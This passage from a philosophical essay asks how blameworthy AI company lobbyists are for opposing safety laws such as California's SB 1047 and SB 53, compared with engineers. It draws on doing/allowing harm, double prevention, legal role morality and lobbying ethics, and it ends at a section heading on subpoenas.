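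The same question helps with safety rules. A company's voluntary safety policy is like Bob's own car, while a state law is more like Victor's car, because the state passed it to protect the public. The comparison isn't perfect because a legislature may repeal its own laws. People have a claim to the protection in a bill that has not passed only if the government already owed it to them.

A company could object that a testing law would make it pay to protect other people. It might compare itself to the client in another of McMahan's examples. The client's accountant misunderstands an instruction and is about to give away 10% of the client's income to save people in a poor village, so the client phones to stop him. Most people would say that the client allows the deaths but does not cause them. But the client had nothing to do with the village's poverty, whereas the tests would protect people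 from the company's own product.

McMahan's test is harder to apply to the lobbyist. Lawmakers are like the firefighter, because they provide the net. The lobbyist persuades the firefighter to move the net, but neither provides nor touches it. The lobbyist does nothing wrong by truthfully saying that two people are about to jump from another building, but telling the firefighter that the first building is empty without having checked is very different.

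Some philosophers treat enabling harm as a third category, between doing harm and allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that people must give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. On this view, an engineer might have to resign to avoid building a dangerous system, while a lobbyist might only have to give up a bonus to avoid fighting the rule that would contain it. A colleague who could have spoken up for the rule would have to give up even less.

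### How people judge enabling

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether ordinary people see enabling as a separate category. They ran three online experiments in the United States, each with 240 people. Each participant read one of eight short stories in which a cart injures Tom at the bottom of a hill. John either pushes the cart, removes a rock that would have stopped it, puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping, or fails to put a rock in the cart's path. Each of these four cases had two versions. In one, John knows that Tom will be hurt and could avoid it at no cost. In the other, he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to.

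In the first experiment, participants chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm" as the better description. The second experiment added "enabling harm" as an option. In the third, participants rated how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom, from 1 to 7. Thirty people read each version in each experiment. The first figure in each cell is for the version in which John knows, and the second is for the version in which he doesn't:

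| What John does | "Doing" (two options) | "Enabling" (three options) | Should compensate Tom (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 83% / 57% | 13% / 53% | 6.2 / 4.9 |
| Removes the rock | 63% / 20% | 37% / 63% | 5.9 / 2.5 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | 60% / 40% | 53% / 77% | 6.0 / 2.6 |
| Does not place a rock | 10% / 7% | 20% / 17% | 4.3 / 2.6 |

When John knew what would happen, people thought he owed Tom about as much for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and clearly more than for standing by. When he didn't know, they thought he owed no more for removing the rock than for standing by.

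Rickless could point out that far fewer people described removing the rock as doing harm when John was innocent, which fits his suggestion that people's view of the agent distorts how they classify the behavior. But the compensation ratings are hard for his view to explain. People thought John owed more when he knowingly removed the rock than when he knowingly left the cart alone, even though he was equally aware of the danger in both cases.

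If people judged lobbying the same way, they would treat Ruth, who fights a bill she believes is good, much like someone who helped build the danger. They would judge Maya, who studied the bill and honestly concluded it would do harm, far less severely. The experiments are only weak evidence for this. The groups were small, and only one more participant chose "enabling" than "doing" to describe knowingly removing the rock. Unlike a lobbyist, John also doesn't have to persuade anybody. Defeating a bill is more like stopping someone else from putting down a rock, which Barry and colleagues did not test.

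### Does defeating a rule cause the harm?

Defeating a rule that would have prevented an accident is an example of double prevention, which means preventing something that would have prevented an outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as causing the outcome. *Double Prevention and Powers* (Mumford and Anjum, 2009) discusses a sprinkler system that corrodes and stops working, after which a small fire starts and the building burns down. If an event causes whatever would not have happened without it, the corrosion caused the building to burn down.

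Mumford and Anjum reject that theory of causation, partly because it allows a cause to act at a distance, with no chain of events connecting it to the effect. They prefer a theory on which causes pass on powers to their effects, as a fire passes on heat. The corrosion passes nothing on to the flames, so on their theory it is not a cause of them. Staff who defeat a rule are among the causes of any accident the rule would have prevented on the theory they reject, but never on the one they prefer.

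Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, argues that the answer depends on whether the safeguard was already at work. In a cocked gun, a part called the sear holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, which releases the spring and fires the gun. This is double prevention, because pulling the trigger stops the sear from stopping the spring, and it clearly causes the gun to fire. Skow calls it interrupting, because the sear was already holding the spring back. In his contrasting example, a malfunction blows up a wartime fighter plane just before it would have received orders to intercept an enemy bomber, and the bomber destroys its target. Skow doesn't count the malfunction as a cause of the destruction, because the safeguard it blocked had not yet begun to work.

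Skow also uses the case of Judge Tally, whose telegram stopped a warning from reaching Ross. The warning was on its way but was not yet preventing the Skelton brothers from killing him, so Tally blocked a safeguard and, on Skow's view, did not cause Ross's death.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a similar case, because the bill had not yet restrained any developer. If Skow is right, the people who brought about the veto did not cause any harm that the bill would have prevented.

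Overriding a state law that is already in force seems more like pulling a trigger only if the law is holding something back, as a gun's sear holds back its spring. Suppose a state bans the release of any model that fails a safety test, and a company has a finished model that failed. If Congress overrides the law and the company releases the model the next day, the lobbyists who obtained the override helped to cause the release. If the company doesn't train the model until a year after the override, the law was never holding that model back, and the override only prevented the law from stopping it later. California's SB 53 is harder to classify because its disclosure and reporting duties may already discourage some carelessness without stopping any particular model.

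It would be strange if blame depended heavily on whether someone blocked a safeguard or interrupted one. One lobbyist might get the testing law vetoed, and another might get it overridden the day after it took effect. If the same model then kills the same people, the second lobbyist doesn't seem much worse than the first. Skow thinks interrupting a safeguard tends to be morally worse than blocking one, but he puts little weight on this argument. Tally only blocked a safeguard, yet he seems about as guilty as if he had lured away a bodyguard who was already protecting Ross.

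People may have relied on the law, which is a better reason to think the override is worse. Lippert-Rasmussen (2015) argues in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it when people reasonably believe that an obstacle to the harm will stay in place. For example, a hospital might skip its own checks on an AI system because state law requires the developer to test it. His argument also covers obstacles that people reasonably expect someone to put in place, but few people could have relied on SB 1047 while Newsom was openly undecided about signing it.

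Lobbyists might reply that overriding a recent law only puts people back where they were before it passed. Skow accepts a defense of this kind for doctors who switch off life support when a patient has no prospect of recovery. But this defense works only if it would have been permissible never to provide the protection. Someone who thinks the state owed its residents the law won't accept that it was permissible to leave them without it.

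### The lawmakers' free choice

Even if removing a safeguard can be as bad as doing harm, lobbyists don't remove laws themselves. A legislator or governor has to agree, and could refuse. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a second person's free and informed choice normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. This applies only if the second person isn't acting together with the first, and either intends the harm or recklessly risks it. Bazargan-Forward (2016) notes in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* that versions of this principle appear in English and American law.

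The principle protects lobbyists less than it may seem to. A governor who vetoes a bill because a company has convinced him that the bill's tests are useless neither intends harm nor recklessly risks it. If the company also hid evidence from him, his choice wasn't informed either. So the principle would protect a lobbyist best when the governor understood the danger and didn't care, and least when he was conscientious and trusted what he had heard.

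Blomberg (2023) goes further in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, arguing that when one person prompts another to act, the other's free choice need not reduce the first person's blame at all. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered someone Omar loved. Stringer expects an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar does. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, with the same chance of success, and kills him. He thinks Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases. He thinks Omar is fully to blame too, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

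If Blomberg is right, a lobbyist who sets out to get a veto can be responsible for it even if the governor chose freely and everything the lobbyist said was true. That doesn't make the lobbyist blameworthy, since the veto may have been a good decision. Nor does it make the lobbyist fully to blame for a later accident, because nobody intended the accident, unlike the outcome in Stringer's case. Blomberg thinks that people who recklessly or negligently cause others to act can be responsible for what those others do, but are less than fully blameworthy for it. His argument covers only results that a person expects to be likely. A lobbyist who makes a veto slightly more probable may still be responsible, but showing that would take a different argument.

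Blomberg seems right that an official's free choice doesn't in itself excuse the lobbyist. That choice can still matter because officials are supposed to check what they hear. A governor has advisers, hears from the bill's supporters and can ask for evidence. If those checks work, a bad argument is less likely to succeed, so making it is less risky. But a lobbyist can't count on the checks after learning that the governor's staff haven't read the bill, or that nobody else in the room understands the model.

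Bazargan-Forward points out an exception to Kadish's observation that each further decision makes the harm less likely. Someone who acts early may give several people the opportunity to do harm, and so create more risk than the person who eventually does it. Lobbying against an industry-wide rule can work like this. The company that defeats the rule may be careful, but a competitor may take advantage of the rule's absence and cause an accident.

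His main argument, however, is that the person who acts later often does something worse. An employee of a construction company carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The vandal wrongs the property's owners, but also wrongs the employee by using the employee's mistake to cause damage the employee must answer for. Similarly, if a chief executive exploits Maya's honest work against a bill in order to release a model that failed its tests, the executive wrongs Maya as well as the people the model hurts. Ruth would have little standing to complain, because she knew the danger and helped anyway.

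This is a reason to judge the chief executive, but not the engineers, more harshly than the lobbyist. An executive usually decides whether to release what the engineers have built, just as a governor decides whether to sign a bill the lobbyist opposes. The engineers' excuse that someone else makes the final decision is weaker when a model does harm before its release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

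### Why lobbying might be graver

An engineer's mistake normally affects one company's models, but a law covers every developer within its scope, so defeating it removes a check on the mistakes of companies the lobbyist has never dealt with. It also removes a later safeguard. A colleague or the company's safety team may notice an engineer's error, but outside testing is meant to catch what all of them miss, and there may be no other check after it.

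The two jobs also differ in what counts as success. Engineers generally want their model to work safely, so an accident is a failure for them. A lobbyist who opposes a testing requirement succeeds when there is no test. The lobbyist can do this without wanting anyone to get hurt, and there is nothing sinister about opposing a test that would detect nothing. The argument is strongest against staff who oppose a test because they expect it to find a problem.

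Lobbying may also be harder to undo, because a lobbyist who changes their mind must wait for the legislature to act, whereas an engineer who discovers a flaw can often fix it in the next version of the model. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53, for example, may have come too late in the session to succeed that year.

### Why building the system might be graver

The best argument for blaming engineers more than lobbyists is that a dangerous model can do harm even under a strict law, if its developer breaks the law or the tests miss the problem, whereas the absence of a law does no harm by itself. But this argument is limited, because an accident that a rule would have prevented requires both the dangerous model and the missing rule. Neither group can show that its own part was unimportant by pointing to the other's.

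Engineers also tend to know more about the danger. They see the test results, while a policy employee may have to take their word that a model is safe. If an engineer tells the policy team that a test is impossible when it is merely expensive, the engineer is responsible for part of the lobbying too.

The strongest practical argument for the lobbyists is that the rule might have failed. A regulator may lack the staff to enforce it, or companies may comply on paper and change nothing. After an accident, investigators can study what the engineers built, but they can only estimate what a defeated law would have done, such as how SB 1047 would have affected the Hugging Face break-in. This uncertainty only partly excuses the lobbyists, because they knew when they opposed the rule that it might work, just as engineers know that a model might fail.

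Some engineers spend their time making models safer, and some policy staff ask for stricter laws. An engineer who helps build a risky model but publicly asks for a law to restrain it seems less blameworthy than a colleague who works on the same model and helps the company fight that law.

McMahan carefully distinguished killing from letting die, but in a passage reproduced on the web page *doing and allowing*, he doubted that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than a whole human life. If he is right, we need to consider how much risk engineers and lobbyists each add, as well as how to classify what they do.

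### An example with numbers

In a hypothetical industry, five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident next year. A proposed rule would cut each company's risk by 0.3 percentage points, or about 1.5 points across the industry. A lobbyist's work makes the rule's defeat 2 percentage points more likely, and so adds about 0.03 points of risk (2% of 1.5). An engineer who is responsible for a hundredth of one company's risk adds 0.01 points, a third as much.

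If the rule would cut each company's risk by only 0.05 points, the order reverses:

| Cut in each company's risk | Cut across five companies | Risk the lobbyist adds | Risk the engineer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 1.5 points | 0.03 points | 0.01 points |
| 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |
| 0.05 points | 0.25 points | 0.005 points | 0.01 points |

With these numbers, the lobbyist adds more risk than the engineer only if the rule would remove more than a tenth of each company's risk. So people will tend to blame the lobbyist more if they are sure the rule would work, and the engineer more if they expect it to produce only paperwork.

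In this example, the comparison also depends on how many companies the stronger rule would cover. If it covered only the lobbyist's own employer, the lobbyist would add 0.006 points, less than the engineer. If it covered two companies, the lobbyist would add 0.012 points, slightly more than the engineer.

People who think enabling harm is less serious than doing it can give the lobbyist's risk less weight. In the first row, they would have to count that risk at less than a third of its size to judge the engineer worse. That would be a large reduction, especially if the lobbyist knew the rule would work.

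The lobbyist's 2 points is the least reliable number, because outsiders can rarely tell how much one person's work affected a decision. If the true figure were 0.2 points, the lobbyist in the first row would add only 0.003 points. The engineer's share is also uncertain. A lead engineer who decides to skip an important test might be responsible for a tenth of the company's risk, or 0.1 points, which is more than the lobbyist adds in any row. An assistant who books the lobbyist's meetings might add almost nothing. Differences within each job can easily be larger than the difference between the two jobs.

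Blame also depends on more than the amount of risk a person adds. Maya and Ruth would add the same risk if they did the same work on the same letter, but Ruth believed the bill would protect people. If Maya is right that the bill would have made accidents more likely, for example by moving safety engineers from testing to paperwork, then both of them made people safer, though only Maya intended to.

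## Does the right to lobby, or the job of advocate, excuse it?

Even if policy staff add more risk than engineers do, they have two defenses that engineers lack. The first is that people have a right to petition their government. The second is that a lobbyist, like a lawyer, may argue a client's case without endorsing it.

### The right to petition

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, freedom of association and the right to petition the government, and lobbying involves all three. *The Law and Ethics of K Street* (Ostas, 2007) explains that petitioning was once a formal procedure in which citizens sent written petitions to Congress and Congress had to respond. The procedure died out by the mid-nineteenth century, partly because Congress did not want to answer the many petitions against slavery. Courts now treat the right mainly as a supplement to freedom of speech.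 They have let Congress require lobbyists to disclose their activities, but they would almost certainly strike down a law that restricted what lobbyists may say about policy.

There are good reasons for this protection. People should be able to tell lawmakers how a law would affect them before it passes, and officials need information that only companies have. Before he became president, John F. Kennedy called lobbyists "expert technicians" who could explain difficult subjects clearly. Hank Dempsey's letter about SB 1047 drew on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, which few legislators could have known about. This defense applies less to OpenAI's letter against the bill, because that letter's main argument, for federal regulation, required no inside knowledge.

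A legal right to do something doesn't make it right to do it. Suppose a man petitions the city council to close the only homeless shelter in town because it lowers the value of his house. The city must not silence him, but his neighbors may still tell him he is behaving badly. The Woodstock Theological Center at Georgetown University made this point in a 2002 book based on interviews with about 50 lobbyists. City Ethics' *Winter Reading*, a review of the book, quotes the book's view that the law protects rights while ethics "seek to determine when they are used in a legitimate and responsible manner." The right to petition is a good reason not to ban lobbying against safety rules, but it does little to answer the charge that a particular lobbyist should not have done it.

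### Do competing interests correct each other?

Nicholas Allard, a lobbyist at Patton Boggs who later became dean of Brooklyn Law School, argues in *Lobbying is an Honorable Profession* (2008) that the political process makes lobbying honorable as well as legal. He describes a "competition to be right" in which no lobbyist has a monopoly on access or information. Lawmakers can check what one lobbyist tells them against their own research, think tanks, the Congressional Research Service and the lobbyist's opponents. They can also change their minds later. After Congress rewrote telecommunications law in 1996, regulators opened more than 180 proceedings on how to apply it, opponents sued, and others began trying to revise it.

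Anthropic's draft federal bill is an example of this kind of correction. Within weeks of Politico publishing it, critics had found its weaknesses and the company had promised to revise it. But this happened only because someone leaked the draft. OpenAI's 2022 white paper on the EU AI Act became public only after the European Parliament had approved its own text, so critics could not answer it before the vote. Allard accepts that the system's ability to correct itself depends on transparency.

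This excuse also depends on having time to correct mistakes. A legislature can pass a bill a year after rejecting it, but that can't undo any deaths in the meantime.

The more serious problem is that some people have nobody to speak for them. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $20 million each and be worth $5 to each of 40 million residents. The rule would do $200 million of good at a cost of $100 million, so it is worth having. Each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist to fight it, but hardly any resident would give up an afternoon to save $5. As Ostas recounts, political scientists in the 1950s often assumed that competition between interest groups would produce acceptable laws. From the 1960s, others used reasoning like that in the example to explain why small, well-organized groups so often win at everyone else's expense.

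Supporters of regulation were well represented in the best-known fights over AI. SB 1047 had famous supporters, and safety groups spent heavily on the 2026 elections. They are probably less well represented when lawmakers settle the details. When California's lawmakers narrowed SB 53's definition of a reportable incident, few members of the public could have known about the change or why it mattered. People in other countries and people not yet born also have no lobbyists in Sacramento.

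Allard (2014) later conceded part of this in *The Seven Deadly Virtues of Lobbyists*. He acknowledges "troubling asymmetries" in influence and suggests giving less advantaged people professional advocates, much as legal aid gives them lawyers. He also argues that limits on lobbying would favor the powerful, who have other ways of getting what they want. This is a sensible case for reform, but until such advocates exist, a lobbyist can't rely on them to argue the other side.

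Some critics object to lobbying itself. The business ethicist Miguel Alzola thinks corporate lobbying undermines political equality, the idea behind "one person, one vote." *The Ethics of Corporate Lobbying* (Dobson 2016), a master's thesis by a professional lobbyist, sets out his case but argues that companies have a duty to lobby in the public interest. Feldman (2014) argues that lobbying contributes to injustice because it stops government from serving the whole population fairly. These may be good reasons to change the rules, but they don't help much in judging individuals. Feldman's argument, for example, would count against Encode's lobbying for SB 53 as well as the trade associations' lobbying against it.

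### The lawyer's excuse

Role morality is the view that a professional role can permit or require acts that would otherwise be wrong. The usual example is a lawyer who defends a client they believe is guilty. On the standard view of lawyers' ethics, lawyers should pursue their clients' lawful goals even when they disapprove of those goals, and are not morally answerable for them. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, representing a client is not an endorsement of the client's views or activities. *The Role of Attorney Conscience* defends this rule as a way to give unpopular people equal access to justice. If lawyers helped only the people they approved of, they would in effect decide who could use the courts.

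Wendel, in *Institutional and Individual Justification in Legal Ethics*, supports the standard view with the philosopher John Rawls's argument that justifying a practice is different from justifying an act within it. A batter who thinks baseball would be better with four strikes can campaign to change the rules, but he can't claim a fourth strike during a game. Similarly, the benefits of the legal system justify having lawyers. The rules of the job then justify what a lawyer does for a particular client, so lawyers don't need to ask each time whether the world would be better off if the client lost.

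The philosopher David Luban disagrees. In *The Inevitability of Conscience* (2008), he borrows another baseball example, from Arthur Applbaum. A batter hits a home run through a neighbor's window. The run counts under the rules of baseball, but he still has to pay for the window. Luban thinks a professional role likewise adds duties without removing the moral obligations that everyone has.

In his 1988 book *Lawyers and Justice*, Luban argued that an appeal to a role is only as strong as the case for the institution behind it. A lawyer who does something otherwise wrong has to show that a duty of the role requires it, that the role needs this duty, that the institution needs the role, and that the institution is good enough to justify the act. He thought the excuse was strongest in criminal defense, where a zealous lawyer protects one person against the power of the state, and much weaker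 in civil cases, where the client may be the more powerful side.

Even some defenders of zealous advocacy would do little to excuse policy staff. Freedman, a legal scholar, thought the adversary system, in which opposing lawyers argue before a neutral judge, was essential to a free society, and that lawyers should not face moral criticism for using lawful but unsavory tactics on a client's behalf. But according to Wendel, he thought it was fair to ask lawyers to justify taking a client. Freedman publicly challenged the lawyer Michael Tigar over representing John Demjanjuk, who was accused of having been a concentration camp guard.

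Wendel calls this inconsistent, because it judges the choice of client by ordinary morality and everything after that by the rules of the role. He would leave lawyers only limited freedom to refuse clients on moral grounds. English barristers, at least in theory, have even less. Under the "cab-rank" rule, they must take clients in the order they arrive, like taxis in a line, with exceptions such as conflicts of interest. The rule is meant to stop people from blaming a barrister for what the client has done.

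No such rule applies to AI policy staff, who applied to work for one company and can leave. A defendant without a lawyer may go to prison, but an AI company without lobbyists would probably still be heard, since its chief executive can meet the governor. The standard view applies better to a company's in-house lawyers when they defend it in court or advise it on complying with a law than when they try to get the law changed.

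Gillers (1999), in *Can a Good Lawyer Be a Bad Person*, points out that clients can't answer every moral criticism by saying they acted legally, and asks why the lawyers who help them should be able to. Ostas argues that clients cannot ethically authorize agents to do what they could not ethically do themselves. If it would be wrong for a chief executive to fight a good safety rule, it would be wrong for the executive's lobbyist too.

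### Is a legislature like a court?

Court procedure makes one-sided argument tolerable. As Ostas describes it, each side has an advocate, the judge is impartial, both sides can challenge the evidence, there is a record, and the loser can appeal. Neither side may talk to the judge privately about the case. A lobbyist, by contrast, may be the only person arguing, may meet officials in private, and may be talking to someone who made up their mind long ago.

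The SB 1047 debate resembled a trial in some ways. Committees heard testimony, both sides published letters, and Governor Newsom gave written reasons for his veto. But Newsom also said that a decision like this one depended on who had called him last, and a judge would be in serious trouble for saying that.

Parties to an American lawsuit can also make each other hand over relevant documents, but a bill's supporters usually can't make its opponents do so. If a company's own tests show that a model is dangerous, even the best-prepared supporter of the bill can't cite those tests without knowing about them. This matters more in AI than in many other industries because AI companies hold so much of the evidence.

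Luban's argument for zealous criminal defense is about protecting vulnerable individuals from the state, so it applies less strongly to a company opposing a bill. The government is proposing to use force against the company, as it does against a defendant, but a company worth billions, with its own lawyers and lobbyists, needs less protection and stands to lose money rather than its liberty.

The advocate's excuse is strongest at an open hearing with well-informed opponents, because a lobbyist can reasonably leave them to make their own case. It is weak in a private meeting with an official who relies on the lobbyist to explain what the bill does.

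### What may a lobbyist ask for?

Suppose a state bill would make developers pay for an outside safety test before releasing a large model. Two companies oppose it, and both argue honestly. Alder thinks the bill is badly drafted because the test would measure the wrong thing and miss dangerous models. Birch thinks the test would work but opposes the bill because testing would cost the company $20 million per model.

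Thomas Susman, a Washington lobbyist quoted by Ostas, would probably see no difference between Alder and Birch from a lobbyist's point of view. He gave the example of a hydroelectric dam that would provide cheap power for the poor but spoil a river, and said it was Congress's job, not his, to decide which was better for the public. The Woodstock Center disagrees. The first of its seven principles for lobbyists is that they must consider the common good as well as the client's interests. According to City Ethics, the center also expects lobbyists to tell officials fully and honestly what the policy they want would do. Under these principles, Alder can oppose the bill. Birch can explain what the test would cost, but its lobbyist would also have to admit that the test works, even though most companies don't hire lobbyists to make such admissions.

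People disagree about the common good, as Susman says, but a lobbyist doesn't need a complete theory of it to see that the public benefits from catching a model that could help someone build a weapon. Ostas adds that lobbyists pursue self-interest even though it is also hard to define.

Ostas's own view lies between Susman's and the Woodstock Center's. He thinks lobbyists have a duty to seek reasonably balanced and just laws, but that the duty depends on who else is taking part. In a well-publicized debate with every side represented, such as the one over gas drilling in Alaska, lobbyists can argue for their client and leave the balancing to Congress. When nobody else is paying attention, they must look after the public interest themselves. He imagines morticians who find they are the only people lobbying over their trade's licensing rules. Ostas says they have no right to press for stricter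 rules than public health requires in order to keep competitors out and raise their prices.

By this standard, Birch could object to the test's cost at a public hearing where safety groups were defending the test, but not in a private meeting with a committee aide who had never heard of it. In the same private meeting, Alder should explain what a better test would look like. Ostas's standard is too lenient if Birch has information that its opponents lack. If only Birch knows that its latest model failed a similar test, the debate isn't balanced, even if a hundred groups are taking part.

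One of his reasons also applies better to the morticians than to AI companies. He argues that because the law uses force, anyone who wants to change it needs a better reason than private gain. The morticians want the state to use force against their competitors, whereas Birch wants the state to leave it alone. Birch's request could still do harm, because the public would bear the risk of an untested model, but the objection to it has to be about that risk.

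The philosopher Joseph Heath justifies letting companies compete for profit on the grounds that competitive markets can be efficient. Steinberg (2017) explains in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* that Heath therefore thinks managers should avoid ways of making money that perfect competition would rule out. A factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river is exploiting a market failure, because the price of its products leaves out the harm to people downstream. Heath has also argued that companies should not oppose regulation that corrects such failures.

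An untested model resembles the factory's waste if strangers would suffer most of the damage from an accident. Alder could still oppose the test because, if Alder is right, it corrects nothing. Whether Birch could oppose it depends on whether the test is worth its cost to society. Suppose the test costs $20 million and an accident would do $10 billion of damage. If the test cut the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point, it would prevent $100 million of damage on average, and Birch should not oppose it. If it cut the chance by only 0.1 points, it would prevent $10 million of damage on average, which is less than the test costs, and Birch would have a fair objection.

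Heath's approach also weakens the common excuse that a company can't afford expensive tests that its rivals skip. That can be a good reason not to test voluntarily, but it is a poor reason to oppose a law that makes the rivals test too. The excuse is stronger if some rivals are abroad and can ignore the law, as OpenAI's Chris Lehane said Chinese companies would.

Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object that Heath's view doesn't rule out significant harms even when markets work perfectly. The second version of the test shows why efficiency may not be enough. Skipping it saves more money than it costs on average, but Birch keeps the savings while strangers bear the risk, and they could reasonably complain. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* argues that when companies seek favors from government and the public suffers, the failure is the government's rather than the market's.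 Staff who judge a safety rule therefore need to ask both whether the market has failed and whether regulators would run the rule well.

John Hasnas, who works on business ethics at Georgetown, gives companies more freedom to resist regulation. In *Lobbying and Self-Defense*, Hasnas (2014) argues that people are never justified in lobbying the government to coerce others just to gain something at their expense that they would not give up voluntarily. He considers such lobbying morally equivalent to attacking the people who would lose, so people may lobby to defend themselves or others, much as they may resist an attack. His view casts suspicion on some of the AI lobbying that looks best on other views. If Darren Kimura was right to suspect that OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 partly to burden smaller rivals, that motive could not have justified the request.

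Alder has a good claim to self-defense, because a useless test would cost it money and protect nobody. Birch has a claim only if it was entitled to release its model untested. If a man is swinging a bat in a crowd and someone grabs his arm, he can't hit back and call it self-defense. If releasing an untested model would wrong the people it endangers, the state is like the person who grabs his arm. People who disagree about the bill will usually also disagree about whether Birch was entitled to release the model untested.

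| | Alder, which thinks the test is useless | Birch, which thinks the test works but costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Susman's advocate | May oppose the bill | May oppose the bill |
| Woodstock principles | May oppose it | May explain the cost, but must also say that the test works |
| Duty to seek balanced laws | May oppose it, and should suggest a better test if nobody else is there to | May oppose it only if the other side is well represented |
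| Market failures | May oppose it if the test really is useless | May oppose it only if the test costs society more than it saves |
| Self-defense | May oppose it | May oppose it only if it was entitled to release the model untested |

Real companies often mix the two. Suppose Birch decides to fight the bill because of the cost, then asks a researcher to look for mistakes in the drafting, and she finds a serious one. Telling the legislature about it serves the public, whatever Birch's motive, because the mistake is real. But if the legislature fixes it and Birch sends her to look for another, she knows that no draft will satisfy the company, so she can no longer tell herself that she is there to improve the bill.

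## Which methods are wrong whatever the merits of the bill?

On every view of lobbying considered so far, Alder, the company that honestly believes the proposed test is useless, may oppose the bill. But it would be wrong for Alder to tell legislators that the test takes two years when it takes two weeks, or to frighten the bill's supporters out of testifying, even if it is right that the test is useless.

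### Why deceiving or intimidating people wrongs them

The public gives legislators the authority to vote on its behalf. A lobbyist who wins a legislator's vote with a false figure uses that authority without her knowing. Her constituents lose out too, because they chose her to weigh the evidence and the false figure kept her from doing so. This is true even if she voted the right way, just as a doctor who lies to get a patient's consent to a necessary operation still takes the decision away from the patient.

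Intimidation makes taking part so burdensome or unpleasant that some people stop, even if it gives no one a false belief. This wrongs the people it targets, and also the officials and citizens who would have learned from them.

Speakers should also have to say who they are, though the reason is less obvious. People in politics rely on testimony and on how many others seem to hold a view, as well as on arguments. An argument is equally good whoever makes it, and if an anonymous account points out a drafting error, anyone can look up the clause. But when a mother tells her followers that Chinese AI frightens her, they take it as evidence of what people like them think. If an agency paid her to say it, they need to know that to judge how much the evidence is worth.

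### Could SB 1047 have sent developers to prison?

Two investors made the best-known disputed claim about SB 1047, that developers could go to jail under it. On June 19, 2024, Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of its partners (Midha, 2024). In its introduction, the firm warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the proposed state regulator "could land a developer in jail for perjury." Midha added that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for hazardous purposes, and that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI. Y Combinator went further, telling legislators in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) reproduces part of the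 letter.

The bill did contain a perjury clause at the time, but perjury means knowingly lying under oath. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called Y Combinator's claim a "scare tactic" and wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agreed with Wiener and added that prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury. It also noted that the bill asked for "reasonable assurance" of safety and specified that this did not mean certainty, so developers would not have had to prove that misuse was impossible.

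Andreessen Horowitz defended itself in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter that its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent to Wiener, according to Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024). The firm conceded that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but it worried that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments about the size and likelihood of a catastrophe, and might face charges for leaving out a remote possibility. This is a fair objection to the clause, and Brookings mentions a similar worry about ambitious prosecutors. But it doesn't make Y Combinator's claim true, because someone who merely fails to foresee a misuse hasn't lied about it.

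Y Combinator's claim was therefore false, and Midha was wrong about what developers would have to prove. Neither mistake shows an intention to deceive. Midha urged listeners to read the bill before calling their representatives, which suggests he wasn't trying to mislead them about what it says. But it was careless not to check what perjury means before telling founders they might go to prison, especially while urging them to lobby. Anyone who repeated the claim after Wiener's letter of July 1 had less excuse.

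People at the two investment firms are to blame for these statements. A lobbyist for OpenAI or Meta doesn't share that blame just for being on the same side, but would if they used the prison claim in a meeting.

The bill's supporters also had a duty to be accurate, and Wiener made a mistake in his letter when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. According to Brookings, the bill at that time would have let the state sue over negligent precautions before any harm occurred, which was the power Anthropic objected to three weeks later.

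### Public support and private requests

Critics accuse OpenAI of calling for regulation in public while trying to weaken it in private. For example, when Sam Altman proposed licensing to the US Senate in May 2023, OpenAI's white paper asking the EU for lighter duties was still unpublished. A company can do this without being deceitful, since it can want one law and dislike a clause in another. A better test of deceit is whether people who believed the company's public statement would feel misled if they read its private requests.

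OpenAI comes closer to failing this test over SB 53. After Governor Newsom signed the bill, Chris Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" it. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode said this was far from what he had experienced. Calvin cited Lehane's letter asking Newsom to accept federal or European commitments in place of the state's rules. OpenAI had made that request publicly, posting the letter on its website in August. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only sent "comments for harmonization with other standards," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

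Kwon's description is accurate but leaves out that harmonizing the standards in this way would have excused OpenAI from most of the law. Lehane may sincerely think that less duplication is an improvement, but most people who read that a company had "worked to improve" a safety law would assume it had tried to make the law safer. The post appeared too late to affect SB 53, but it could lead legislators to trust OpenAI more than they should when they write the next bill. Unlike the prison claim, the post came from a company's own policy chief.

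### The subpoenas

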